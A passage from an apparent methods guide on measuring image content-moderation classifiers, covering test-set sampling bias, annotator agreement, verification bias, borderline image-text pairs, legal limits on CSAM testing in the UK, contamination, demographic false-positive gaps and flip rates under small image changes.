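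The false negative rate is measured on unsafe pictures that rank near the top of a search for one of the 158 keywords, and these are likely to be typical examples of their kind. A new hate symbol that nobody thought to search for is missing from the test, and a classifier is also likely to miss it. Four of the five conventional classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested are built on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with words. If the search engine also ranks pictures with CLIP, the test set contains mainly pictures that CLIP matches well with words, which may favor these four classifiers. The measured false negative rate is then probably lower than it would be in ordinary use.

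The false positive rate is probably too high, because every safe picture in the set also came from a search for something unsafe. A search for a violent keyword could bring up a film poster or a boxing match, which are much easier to flag by mistake than a photograph of a kitchen. Such pictures are useful for comparing classifiers, but a false positive rate of 10% on them doesn't mean a website would wrongly flag 10% of its users' holiday photographs.

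The search also shaped the mix of pictures. About 40% of the pictures that remained are unsafe, far more than on a typical website, which affects precision and F1. Because each category got a similar number of keywords, the number of pictures in a category has little to do with how common that content is. An overall false negative rate is an average of the rates for each category, weighted by this mix. A tester who knows the mix on a particular website can use the formula for stratified sampling to reweight the results by category.

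The 12,932 pictures came from searches on 158 keywords, or about 82 pictures per keyword. Pictures from the same search tend to resemble each other even when none is a duplicate, so the set probably carries less information than the same number of independent pictures would. A cluster bootstrap that resamples keywords instead of single pictures would account for this.

### How far the annotators agreed

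Kappa measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. For Fleiss' version, the tester takes the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same label to a picture and averages it over all pictures. If that average is P, and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

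In UnsafeBench, 47% of the final labels are "safe", 31% "unsafe" and 22% "not applicable". If the individual annotators used the labels in about the same proportions, chance agreement would be 0.47² + 0.31² + 0.22², or 0.37. A kappa of 0.47 then corresponds to P = 0.37 + 0.47 × 0.63, or about 0.67, so two people who had read the same definitions gave the same picture different labels about a third of the time. Qu and colleagues call this moderate agreement, the usual term for a kappa of this size.

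Comparing kappas can mislead when test sets have different mixes of safe and unsafe pictures. Suppose two annotators each call 2% of a website's pictures unsafe and agree on 98% of all pictures. Chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%, so kappa is only 0.49, almost the same as in UnsafeBench. Reporting the raw agreement and the share of each label next to kappa avoids the confusion.

Low agreement among annotators limits how small an error rate the test can measure. If a larger panel would have called 10% of the "unsafe" pictures safe, a classifier that agreed perfectly with the larger panel would appear to miss 10% of unsafe pictures. A difference of two or three percentage points between classifiers could then come from the labels. One check is to calculate error rates separately for pictures on which all annotators agreed. If a classifier does badly even on those, disputed labels are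 not the explanation.

Label errors distort the measured false negative rate more when unsafe pictures are rare. On the website from the earlier example, with 1,000 unsafe pictures and 999,000 safe ones, suppose reviewers recognise every unsafe picture but also wrongly label 1% of the safe ones as unsafe. A perfect classifier would pass all 9,990 of those mislabelled pictures, so its apparent false negative rate would be 9,990/10,990, or 91%. Having a second person check every picture labelled unsafe removes most of these errors with a modest amount of extra work.

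High agreement wouldn't prove the labels were right either, because three colleagues may share a background and misread a meme or a foreign symbol in the same way.

### Leaving out unclear pictures

The annotators discarded 2,786 pictures, more than a fifth of those they looked at. A deployed classifier has to block or allow every picture, even a blurry one.

Suppose a classifier misses 405 of the 4,048 unsafe pictures, or 10.0%. Suppose also that 800 of the discarded pictures broke the policy and the classifier missed half of them. Its false negative rate on all the unsafe pictures would be 805/4,848, or 16.6%. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that discarding pictures lowers the measured rate, since pictures that puzzle people are probably difficult for classifiers too.

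The exclusions also affect comparisons between real and AI-generated pictures. The team removed 13% of the pictures from LAION-5B but 29% of those from Lexica, so the Lexica half lost more of its hard cases. A tester can avoid this problem by also submitting the unclear pictures and reporting what share of them the classifier flagged, without calling those decisions right or wrong.

### When people review only the flagged pictures

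Many companies have people review the pictures their classifier flags, because those are the ones that need a decision. These reviews provide reference labels with little extra work, but they cause verification bias, which medical researchers know from studies where only patients who test positive get the definitive examination.

Reviews of flagged pictures are enough to calculate precision but not the false negative rate, because every miss is among the pictures nobody reviewed. Appeals have the same limitation, since users rarely complain when a service leaves their picture up.

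The solution is to also review a random sample of the pictures that the classifier passed. In the invented example below, a service receives 100,000 pictures. Its staff review all 5,000 that the classifier flagged and a random sample of 1,900 from the 95,000 that it passed.

| | Pictures | Reviewed | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
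| Not flagged | 95,000 | 1,900 | 20 | 1,000 |

Each audited picture stands for 50, so the 20 misses in the audit represent about 1,000. The estimated false negative rate is 1,000/(4,000 + 1,000), or 20%. Forgetting the weights and dividing 20 misses by the 4,020 unsafe pictures found would give 0.5%.

The Wilson interval for 20 in 1,900 runs from 0.68% to 1.62%. Applied to 95,000 pictures, it gives about 650 to 1,540 misses, so the false negative rate is between 14% and 28%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 misses, so reviewing more flagged pictures would not reduce it.

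A plain random audit works poorly when violations are very rare. The website with a million pictures had 30 misses among 989,040 passed pictures. An audit of 10,000 passed pictures would find none of the misses about three times out of four. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 297 misses, which would allow a false negative rate as high as 23% when the true rate is 3%. A stratified or importance sample works better here if it favours passed pictures that another classifier flags or that users have reported.

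An outside tester can avoid verification bias by labelling a whole collection before submitting any of it to the classifier. Labelling first also keeps the annotators from seeing the classifier's decisions, which could otherwise influence them in doubtful cases. But the bias can return if the tester used another classifier to find the unsafe pictures, because unsafe pictures that both classifiers miss never enter the test.

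### Judging a classifier by someone else's policy

A classifier can follow its own rules perfectly and still do badly on a test that uses different rules. Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsafe pictures, of which 200 are sexual, and a nudity detector catches 180 of those and nothing else. Its false negative rate is 10% on the content it was built to detect and 82% on the whole set. The 82% is the right figure for a website that uses the detector as its only filter, but it is a poor measure of how well the detector works.

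Qu and colleagues read each classifier's documentation and training data and scored it only on the categories it covered. NudeNet, for example, was scored only on sexual content, while Q16, which sorts pictures into morally positive and negative, was scored on all 11 categories except sexual content and spam. This matching required judgement. For Q16, they had to work out which of OpenAI's categories corresponded to ideas such as "harm", "inequality" and "degradation" in its training data. They assumed that GPT-4V, OpenAI's general-purpose model, covered every category because the categories came from OpenAI's own policy.

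People who agree on a category may still disagree about which pictures belong in it. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by content and intention regardless of form, so a painted nude can be as unsafe as a photographed one, although they note that this is an open question. A classifier whose operator deliberately allows nudity in paintings would score worse under this rule. Policies also change, and OpenAI revised the one behind UnsafeBench in January 2024. A tester who uses someone else's labels therefore needs to know which version the annotators applied.

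A tester who sees only yes or no answers can't tell which rule produced a decision. If the operator publishes its policy, the tester can have people label the pictures once under that policy and once under the tester's own. Decisions that are wrong under the operator's policy are classifier errors, while those that are wrong only under the tester's policy reflect a disagreement about what to ban.

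### Borderline pictures and pictures with words

Some pictures fall between safe and unsafe, but a yes-or-no label must count them as one or the other. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, adds a "borderline" class for material that refers to something harmful without promoting it, often for education or discussion. Its test set has 8,187 picture-text pairs: 2,186 safe, 3,312 borderline and 2,689 unsafe.

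With a class this large, its treatment can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of the unsafe items, 50% of the borderline ones and 5% of the safe ones. With the proportions in VLSU, the same decisions give these error rates:

| Borderline items count as | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.0% | 32.1% |
| Unsafe | 29.8% | 5.0% |
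| Neither (left out) | 5.0% | 5.0% |

None of the three rows is wrong, but the last one doesn't show any of the difficult decisions behind it. Reporting the share flagged in each of the three classes lets readers choose for themselves.

VLSU also shows that a picture's meaning can depend on the words next to it. One example combines a photograph of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Both are harmless alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. To build such pairs, Palaskar and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro propose ideas for pictures, retrieved real photographs to match, and generated texts to go with them. Three expert annotators then judged the picture alone, the text alone and the combination. Each of these judgments had three levels, so 27 patterns were possible, but only 17 occurred, partly because a clearly unsafe text makes the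 whole pair unsafe.

The tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, correctly classified about 90% of pairs in which the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe. They correctly classified between 20% and 55% of pairs in which a harmless picture and a harmless text were unsafe together. In 34% of the errors on combined meaning, the model had judged both the picture and the text correctly.

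Annotators for an image classifier test should therefore see exactly what the classifier sees. If they read the caption but the classifier gets only the picture, the false negative rate will include misses that no image classifier could avoid. If they see only the picture but the product also checks the caption, the reference labels will be wrong for picture-caption pairs like the rooftop example.

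In VLSU, the best models reached an F1 of 74.6%, against 91% for people, when borderline pairs were counted as safe. The human figure compares each annotator with the majority vote of three annotators, which includes that annotator's own vote. Three people choosing between two labels by tossing coins would match their own majority 75% of the time. This overlap somewhat inflates the human figure, but the figure is far enough above the models' that a real gap is likely.

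Palaskar and colleagues also tested how models respond when given these pairs as requests. Changing the instructions given to Gemini 1.5 cut its refusal rate on borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also cut its refusal rate on unsafe ones from 90.8% to 53.9%. A test set without borderline requests would have shown only that the model refused fewer unsafe ones.

### Pictures that a tester may not lawfully hold

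Some of the most harmful pictures, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), can't go into an ordinary test set. UnsafeBench contains none, so its results for sexual content don't measure how well a classifier detects CSAM. In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime even if it is AI-generated, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

Services add their own rules. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM and not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model. It offers a separate classifier for suspected CSAM, but only to organisations it has approved. The general model's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so testing it with such pictures would be misdirected anyway. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* states that the general service is no substitute for dedicated detection.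 Dedicated detection uses hash matching for known material and classifiers for material that is not on any list. Hash matching compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known material, and still works if someone has resized or compressed the file.

The performance of those classifiers is about to matter more in the UK. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, finalised rules in November that will require large platforms to detect previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

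UK law has begun to allow authorised testing, but it does not clearly cover this kind. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records how the minister, Lord Hanson, presented the government's proposal to the House of Lords in November 2025. He described it broadly as a defence for authorised people who test and investigate technologies for CSAM. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and the sections on testing came into force on 29 June.

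Those sections don't protect anyone by themselves. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make it a crime to break the conditions. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made any such regulations.

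The Act also defines testing narrowly, as investigating whether a technology was made for creating prohibited material or could be used to create it. This covers testing an image generator, and arguably its output filters, but on a plain reading it doesn't cover testing whether a stand-alone classifier recognises existing pictures. The new defence may therefore not protect a researcher who measures such a classifier's false negative rate.

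### What proxies and custodians can show

A proxy is lawful material that resembles the prohibited material in some respect. For a CSAM classifier, a tester might check separately whether it recognises nudity in lawful pictures of adults and whether it can tell children from adults in ordinary photographs. Poor results would be a warning sign, but good results are harder to interpret. If a system recognised sexual content in 95% of relevant pictures and a child's age in 90%, it would get both right in 85% to 90% of cases, depending on how many of the errors fell on the same pictures. Even that range assumes that the two rates stay the same on the prohibited pictures, which the tester has never been able to use, and there is little reason to expect that.

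Lawful pictures are much better suited to measuring the false positive rate, because the safe pictures a classifier might wrongly flag are lawful. Family beach photographs, collected with the families' consent, are examples of these pictures rather than proxies for them. An approved tester could therefore measure how often a CSAM classifier wrongly flags innocent family photographs, even without being able to measure how often it misses abuse.

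The best way to measure the false negative rate is through a test run by a custodian, an organisation that is legally allowed to hold child abuse images. UK police, for example, hold millions of unique files in the Child Abuse Image Database. The custodian runs the classifier on its pictures and releases only the numbers caught and missed. Outsiders can then calculate an interval as for any other test, although they have to trust the custodian's labels.

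If the product uses hash matching before its classifier, such a test can easily measure the matching instead. The product may catch nearly every file in a police database because the files' fingerprints are already on its list. According to the government factsheet, the scanning tool used at the UK border has the same limitation and detects only material already in the database. To test the classifier, the custodian has to switch off the matching or use files that are not yet on the lists.

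Known material also differs from new material. A police database contains the pictures investigators found and lacks those that escaped detection, which is verification bias again. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, more than 260 times as many as the year before. A false negative rate measured on older photographs may not hold for these videos. A custodian can reduce the problem by testing on recently received files and reporting results by year and by whether the material is AI-generated.

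### Test pictures that the classifier has already seen

A test set stops being a fair test if its pictures were in the classifier's training data, a problem known as contamination. Let c be the share of unsafe test pictures that the classifier saw in training, q its miss rate on those, and p its miss rate on new ones. The measured rate is then

(1 − c) × p + c × q

If a classifier misses 10% of new pictures but only 1% of those it was trained on, and 30% of the test set was in its training data, the measured miss rate is 7.3%. Adding more pictures from the same source narrows the confidence interval but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 10%.

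Some of UnsafeBench's test pictures may also have been used to train one of the classifiers it tests. LAION's NSFW classifier was trained on part of LAION-400M, and the real photographs in the test come from that collection's successor, LAION-5B. Qu and colleagues found that this classifier did better on the real photographs than on the AI-generated pictures, and attributed the difference to its training on real pictures only. That explanation is reasonable, but contamination would also improve the classifier's results on the real photographs. Comparing the fingerprints of the training and test pictures would show how much they overlap.

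Nobody outside the company can compare the test pictures with a proprietary classifier's training data if that data is secret. The risk that the two overlap also grows as a test set ages. Qu and colleagues share UnsafeBench with researchers on request and used it to train their own classifier, which they also tested on five other datasets. Others can train on UnsafeBench without disclosing it. The web data used to train large vision-language models may also include the pictures, though probably not the annotators' labels, and pictures without labels are likely to help less.

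A tester who sees only yes-or-no answers can look for contamination by comparing the miss rate on an old public set with the rate on similar pictures made after the classifier's release. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 7.3% and 10%, the tester needs about 1,700 old and 1,700 new unsafe pictures. The new pictures may be harder for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar style, so a gap is evidence of contamination but not proof.

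Preventing contamination is easier than detecting it. Testers can keep their pictures private, but the service receives a copy of every picture they submit, and its operator may keep that copy. Testers who plan to repeat a test are safer holding back part of the collection and submitting a new portion each time.

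## Do the errors fall more on some people and some kinds of picture?

Errors often fall more on some people and some kinds of picture. A tester can measure the difference using only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, the reference labels and a record of who or what each picture shows. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of harmless web pictures of women, compared with 0.7% of those of men. Explaining such a gap is harder, because pictures of women and men also differ in other ways.

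### Comparing two groups

Each group's false positive rate has to be calculated from its safe pictures alone, because including unsafe ones distorts the comparison between groups. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of unsafe pictures and 5% of safe ones, regardless of who is in them. If half of one group's test pictures are unsafe but only a tenth of another's are, it flags 47.5% of the first group's pictures and 13.5% of the second's, even though its error rates are the same for both. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) makes the same point about language models that refuse requests mentioning particular groups.

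If the two groups have rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ pictures, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Leu and colleagues tested 4,037 web pictures of women and 7,069 of men, so the gap of 17.9 percentage points between the two groups has an interval from 16.7 to 19.1.

Like the Wald interval, this formula is unreliable when failures are rare. The statistician Robert Newcombe's alternative combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. If d is the difference and each rate's Wilson interval runs from l to u, the limits are

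d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) and d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The five-class network in the same audit flagged about 63 of 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people and one of 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people. The difference in flag rates is between 0.38 and 0.90 percentage points by the simple formula, and between 0.17 and 0.85 by Newcombe's. Newcombe's lower limit is the better one to report because it is more cautious and one group had only a single flag.

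### Three classifiers on ordinary photographs

Leu and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how image classifiers' NSFW decisions vary with gender, skin tone and age. They used pictures from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a public collection gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, a public collection annotated by hand. Other researchers had labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of people in both, and their age in GCC. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label, and treated all of them as safe. The 11,685 pictures without people served as a control set.

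| False positive rate | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The control set gives a baseline for each classifier. LAION's classifier wrongly flagged one control picture but 834 of the 11,106 GCC pictures, so its errors are strongly linked to the presence of people. The safety checker flagged 131 control pictures, about the same share as in MSCOCO, so people were not the main reason for its errors in MSCOCO. The control set can't isolate the cause, though, because its pictures also come from a different source.

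The published rates for women and men imply that LAION's classifier flagged about 795 pictures in GCC, but the published total is 834. Even if the other 39 were all pictures of men, the gap between women and men would still be over 17 points.

Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for the camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity. All three classifiers also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. The largest difference was again LAION's on GCC, where it flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people.

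The results for age are less certain. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29 and 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. For children under 15, the paper's table gives 1.2%, but its text says they were flagged most often. The five-class network flagged 1.1% of the pictures of children and none of the 223 pictures of people over 64. By the rule of three, the true rate for the older group could still be as high as 1.3%, so the result doesn't show that older people are flagged less often than children.

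The audit measured only false positives, because Leu and colleagues lacked well-labelled unsafe pictures and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping them. They therefore couldn't tell whether LAION's classifier judges pictures of women less accurately or just flags them more readily. If it flags them more readily, it may also miss fewer unsafe pictures of women than of men. The audit also assumed that every test picture was safe. The creators of GCC had filtered out pornography, but any that remained would count as false positives if flagged. Having people review the 834 flagged pictures would show how many were unsafe, and would take little work.

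All of these rates can be calculated from labels alone, but Leu and colleagues also mapped the pixels that influenced each decision, which takes more than labels. For the five-class network, they used Grad-CAM, which relies on the network's activations and gradients. For the others, they used RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. RISE doesn't require access to the model's internals, but a clearly flagged picture may stay flagged whichever part is hidden, in which case the labels don't show which pixels mattered.

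The maps for LAION's classifier centred on faces. In one picture, the map highlighted a woman's face even though the man beside her showed much more skin. The safety checker reacted to sausages, bananas and doughnuts, perhaps because some of its 17 undisclosed concepts describe similar shapes. A tester who saw only the labels could have noticed that the checker flagged sausages, but not that LAION's classifier focused on faces.

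### Other models and other kinds of picture

Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested newer, instruction-tuned vision-language models on the same annotated part of GCC. Two were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Models that reasoned before deciding were not consistently fairer, although reviewers can check their written explanations. Because the direction of bias varies between models, an audit of one classifier is a poor guide to another, and averaging the gaps across several models could hide opposite biases.

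The kind of picture can matter more than the gender of the person in it. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three open classifiers on 143 contemporary artistic nudes that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They counted all the art as safe.

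| Classifier | Censored art wrongly flagged | WikiArt female nudes wrongly flagged | WikiArt male nudes wrongly flagged | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble, flagged the least art, but it also missed over a quarter of the pornography, so it is more permissive about nudity in general rather than better at recognising art. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged significantly more female than male nudes, while OpenNSFW2 had no such gap overall. OpenNSFW2's errors depended more on when the work was made. It flagged 51% of female nudes from before 1800 and 21% of those made since 2000.

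All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt pictures, and 93% of these include a female body. This is weaker evidence of bias than it would be in a balanced collection, because this one has about four times as many female nudes as male ones. The concentration on one painter is more striking. Eleven of the 81 are by Zinaida Serebriakova, who has 53 pictures in the collection, while only three are by Amedeo Modigliani, who has 54.

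Errors can also depend on which harms a classifier recognises. *What counts as harm?* (2026) describes a test of commercial moderation tools on 100 thumbnails from pornographic videos. The tools flagged guns as violent but missed strangulation. A single false negative rate for "violence" would hide this difference.

### Could the pictures explain the gap?

A group comparison is only fair if the groups' pictures are equally hard to classify, and in GCC the women's and men's pictures differ. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) labelled GCC in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* and found that 42.8% of the women were posing, compared with 21% of the men, while men were far more often playing sport. A classifier that flagged 20% of posing people and 2% of everyone else, regardless of gender, would flag 9.7% of the women and 5.8% of the men.

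If the classifier reacts only to a feature of the picture, such as posing, and not to gender, the ratio of the false positive rate for women to the rate for men can't be larger than the ratio of the shares of their pictures with that feature. Posing is about twice as common among women, so it could explain a ratio of about two at most. The safety checker's ratio on GCC is 1.3, which posing could explain. LAION's is 28. To explain that ratio on its own, a feature such as swimwear or lingerie would have to be at least 28 times as common in the pictures of women as in those of men.

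Part of the skin-tone gap may be due to gender. In the MSCOCO pictures that Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) labelled for *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, women make up about 33% of the lighter-skinned group and 24% of the darker-skinned group, counting only pictures labelled male or female. If LAION's classifier flagged pictures based on gender alone, at the MSCOCO rates in the table, it would flag about 2.2% of the lighter-skinned group and 1.8% of the darker-skinned group. That difference would account for roughly a third of the observed gap of 1.2 points.

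The usual remedy is to sort the pictures by content, calculate each group's rate within each kind of picture, and average those rates using the same weights for both groups. This would remove the gap in the posing example. To sort pictures by bare skin, a tester could use a measure from *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which divides the area of exposed body skin, excluding the face, by the total area of body skin, face, clothes and hair.

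The choice of features to adjust for is partly a policy decision. A tester who adjusts for bare skin accepts it as a legitimate reason to flag more pictures. Adjusting for make-up or long hair would be a mistake, because a classifier can use them to recognise women, and the adjustment would then hide the bias the tester is trying to measure.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Matched pairs avoid much of this problem. The tester submits two versions of a picture that differ in one attribute and checks whether the decision changes. McNemar's test, described earlier for two classifiers, works here too. Suppose that in 300 pairs, each with one version showing a woman and the other a man, the classifier flags only the woman's version 24 times and only the man's version six times. The flag rates differ by six percentage points, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 700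 tests.

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two reporters informally tested commercial tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs. Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a 96% score for "raciness" and a comparable picture of two men 14%. One of the reporters, Gianluca Mauro, then posed bare-chested, and his picture scored below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and was 99% when the bra was beside him.

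The bra test is the better controlled experiment because the person stayed the same, but it shows a reaction to a garment, not to women. The investigation also gave no error rates for a defined set of pictures. Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a disproportionately high rate of false positives for women. The published examples can't settle the matter, but they remain useful as history and as ideas for a larger test.

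The method can be used at large scale on text, because swapping a word is easy. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to text moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They used some of the queries to measure ordinary group error rates. One dataset had 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400.

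The substitution test used 34 pairs of neutral terms, each with one word for a marginalised group and one for a dominant group. Inserting the terms into template sentences gave 25,738 sentence pairs, and real social media posts gave another 9,190. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latin American people often scored slightly lower than "white".

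The two methods sometimes gave conflicting results. Google's error rates had suggested a strong bias concerning Muslims, but swapping the identity terms produced no large effect. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words in the same sentences, such as "Islam", caused the errors. A substitution test measures only the effect of the words it swaps. It also works only if the swap leaves the meaning otherwise unchanged, so the researchers preferred short, explicit sentences.

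*Watching the Watchers*, a pilot study (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), compared the services' scores, but it reports that they also return a yes-or-no flag. A tester could therefore count changed flags instead, though that count would miss any bias too small to move a score across the threshold.

Pictures are much harder to alter cleanly. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in 1,352 photographs, and human reviewers accepted only 374 of the results. The editor tended to remove make-up when it made a woman look like a man, so the reviewers had to allow for that change too.

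Passing a matched-pair test doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. When classifiers were trained to recognise blond hair, one training method cut the share of edited pairs with mismatched decisions from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap between the sexes in the original photographs grew from 47 to 51 points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which differs on average between women and men but stays the same when the editor changes only the face. A classifier that relies on hair length can pass the test and still treat the two groups very differently. A thorough audit therefore needs both matched pairs and error rates for each group.

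Another option is to pair real photographs. Zhao and colleagues masked the people in each picture and matched every picture of a darker-skinned person with one of a lighter-skinned person in a similar scene. They kept the most similar 40% of pairs, 876 pictures in all. A model trained to guess skin tone from the masked scenes then did no better than chance, which suggests the matching worked. But masking hides clothing and pose, which may matter most to a nudity classifier.

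Editing can also change the harmful detail without changing the person. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of over 3,020 pictures this way, with edits such as adding an insulting gesture. Editing both the person and the detail would show whether a classifier misses the same gesture (a false negative) more often when people from one group make it.

### When the group labels are uncertain

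These audits rely on how strangers perceive a person, which may not match who that person is. In GCC, Garcia and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.89 for gender, but only 0.59 for lighter or darker skin and 0.44 for age. If a is the share of the pictures labelled "women" that actually show men, and b is the share of those labelled "men" that show women, then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

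If annotators mislabel 10% of each group, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, a true gap of 20 points appears as 16. But if annotators and the classifier both take long hair as a sign of a woman, flagged men with long hair end up in the women's group and make the gap look larger.

Leaving out uncertain cases creates a different problem, because it can exclude some kinds of people more than others. For MSCOCO, annotators marked 26.6% of people as "unsure" for gender. They contradicted each other most often about children, people with hidden faces, and people who don't fit stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Leu and colleagues left out the uncertain pictures, even though their results suggest that gender nonconformity affects the decisions. It is better to report the uncertain pictures as a separate group and repeat the comparison using only pictures on which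 every annotator agreed.

### Many groups, many comparisons

Splitting the data by two genders, two skin tones and four age groups gives 16 subgroups, and testing three classifiers on each makes 48 comparisons. Even if no subgroup differed from the average, about 2.4 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91% if the tests were independent.

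The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and flags that group and all those before it. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, an uncorrected test flags four groups, Benjamini-Hochberg three and Bonferroni one.

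*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) favours the lenient kind of control for finding problem groups, because a false alarm does less harm than wrongly certifying a system as fair. It also tests whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, such as five points, rather than just whether it differs from zero, so that trivial differences in huge test sets don't count as findings. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develop newer tests for the same purpose.

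No correction can make up for having too few pictures of a group. Only 226 of the 15,762 pictures that Zhao and colleagues annotated show darker-skinned women. If a classifier wrongly flagged 11 of them, the Wilson interval for that error rate would run from 2.7% to 8.5%. Testers who care about such a group need to collect extra pictures of it before the test, and should check any unexpected gap on a fresh sample.

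## How stable is the decision when the picture changes slightly?

The previous section used matched pairs to test whether changing the person in a picture changes the decision. The same comparison can measure the flip rate, which is the share of pictures whose decision changes after a change that shouldn't matter. A decision can flip because the classifier gives different answers to the same file, because ordinary processing such as resizing moves the score across the threshold, or because the picture's style or source is unfamiliar to the classifier. A tester who doesn't separate these causes may blame resizing for flips caused by randomness in the service.

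Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 pictures. After recompression, it passes 12 of those 100 and flags eight of the other 900. The flip rate is 20/1,000, or 2.0%, with a Wilson interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. The total falls only from 100 to 96 flags, so a tester who compared totals would hardly notice the changes. But 12% of the flagged pictures lost their flag, which may matter most to a website that relies on the filter. Flip rates are more useful when testers report each direction separately.

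### Testing without reference labels

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. The tester transforms an input by a fixed rule and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relationship, which *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) calls the metamorphic relation. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.4 can still check that a program gives the same sine for 0.4 and π − 0.4. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) lists earlier uses of the method in machine learning, including eight relations for testing image classifiers. For a safety classifier, the usual relation is that both versions of a picture get the same decision. The relation can also be one-sided, such as requiring the classifier to flag a collage if it contains a picture that breaks the policy.

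The test uses the classifier's first decision as the baseline, so nobody has to decide whether the picture is unsafe. This avoids the cost of reference labels and disagreements about them. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial image-moderation services this way and found that all three changed some decisions when the picture changed but its content stayed recognisable.

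A flip rate also sets a minimum for the error rate. If the change really doesn't matter, both versions have the same correct answer, so every flip contains exactly one mistake. Let F be the flip rate and B the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong in both versions. Then

average error rate over the two versions = F/2 + B

A flip rate of 8% means at least 4% of the decisions are wrong, but the tester can't tell which ones or whether they are misses or wrong flags.

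A low flip rate is not evidence that a classifier is accurate, because the test can't measure errors that stay the same when the picture changes slightly. A classifier that never flags anything has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that misses the same hate symbol every time.

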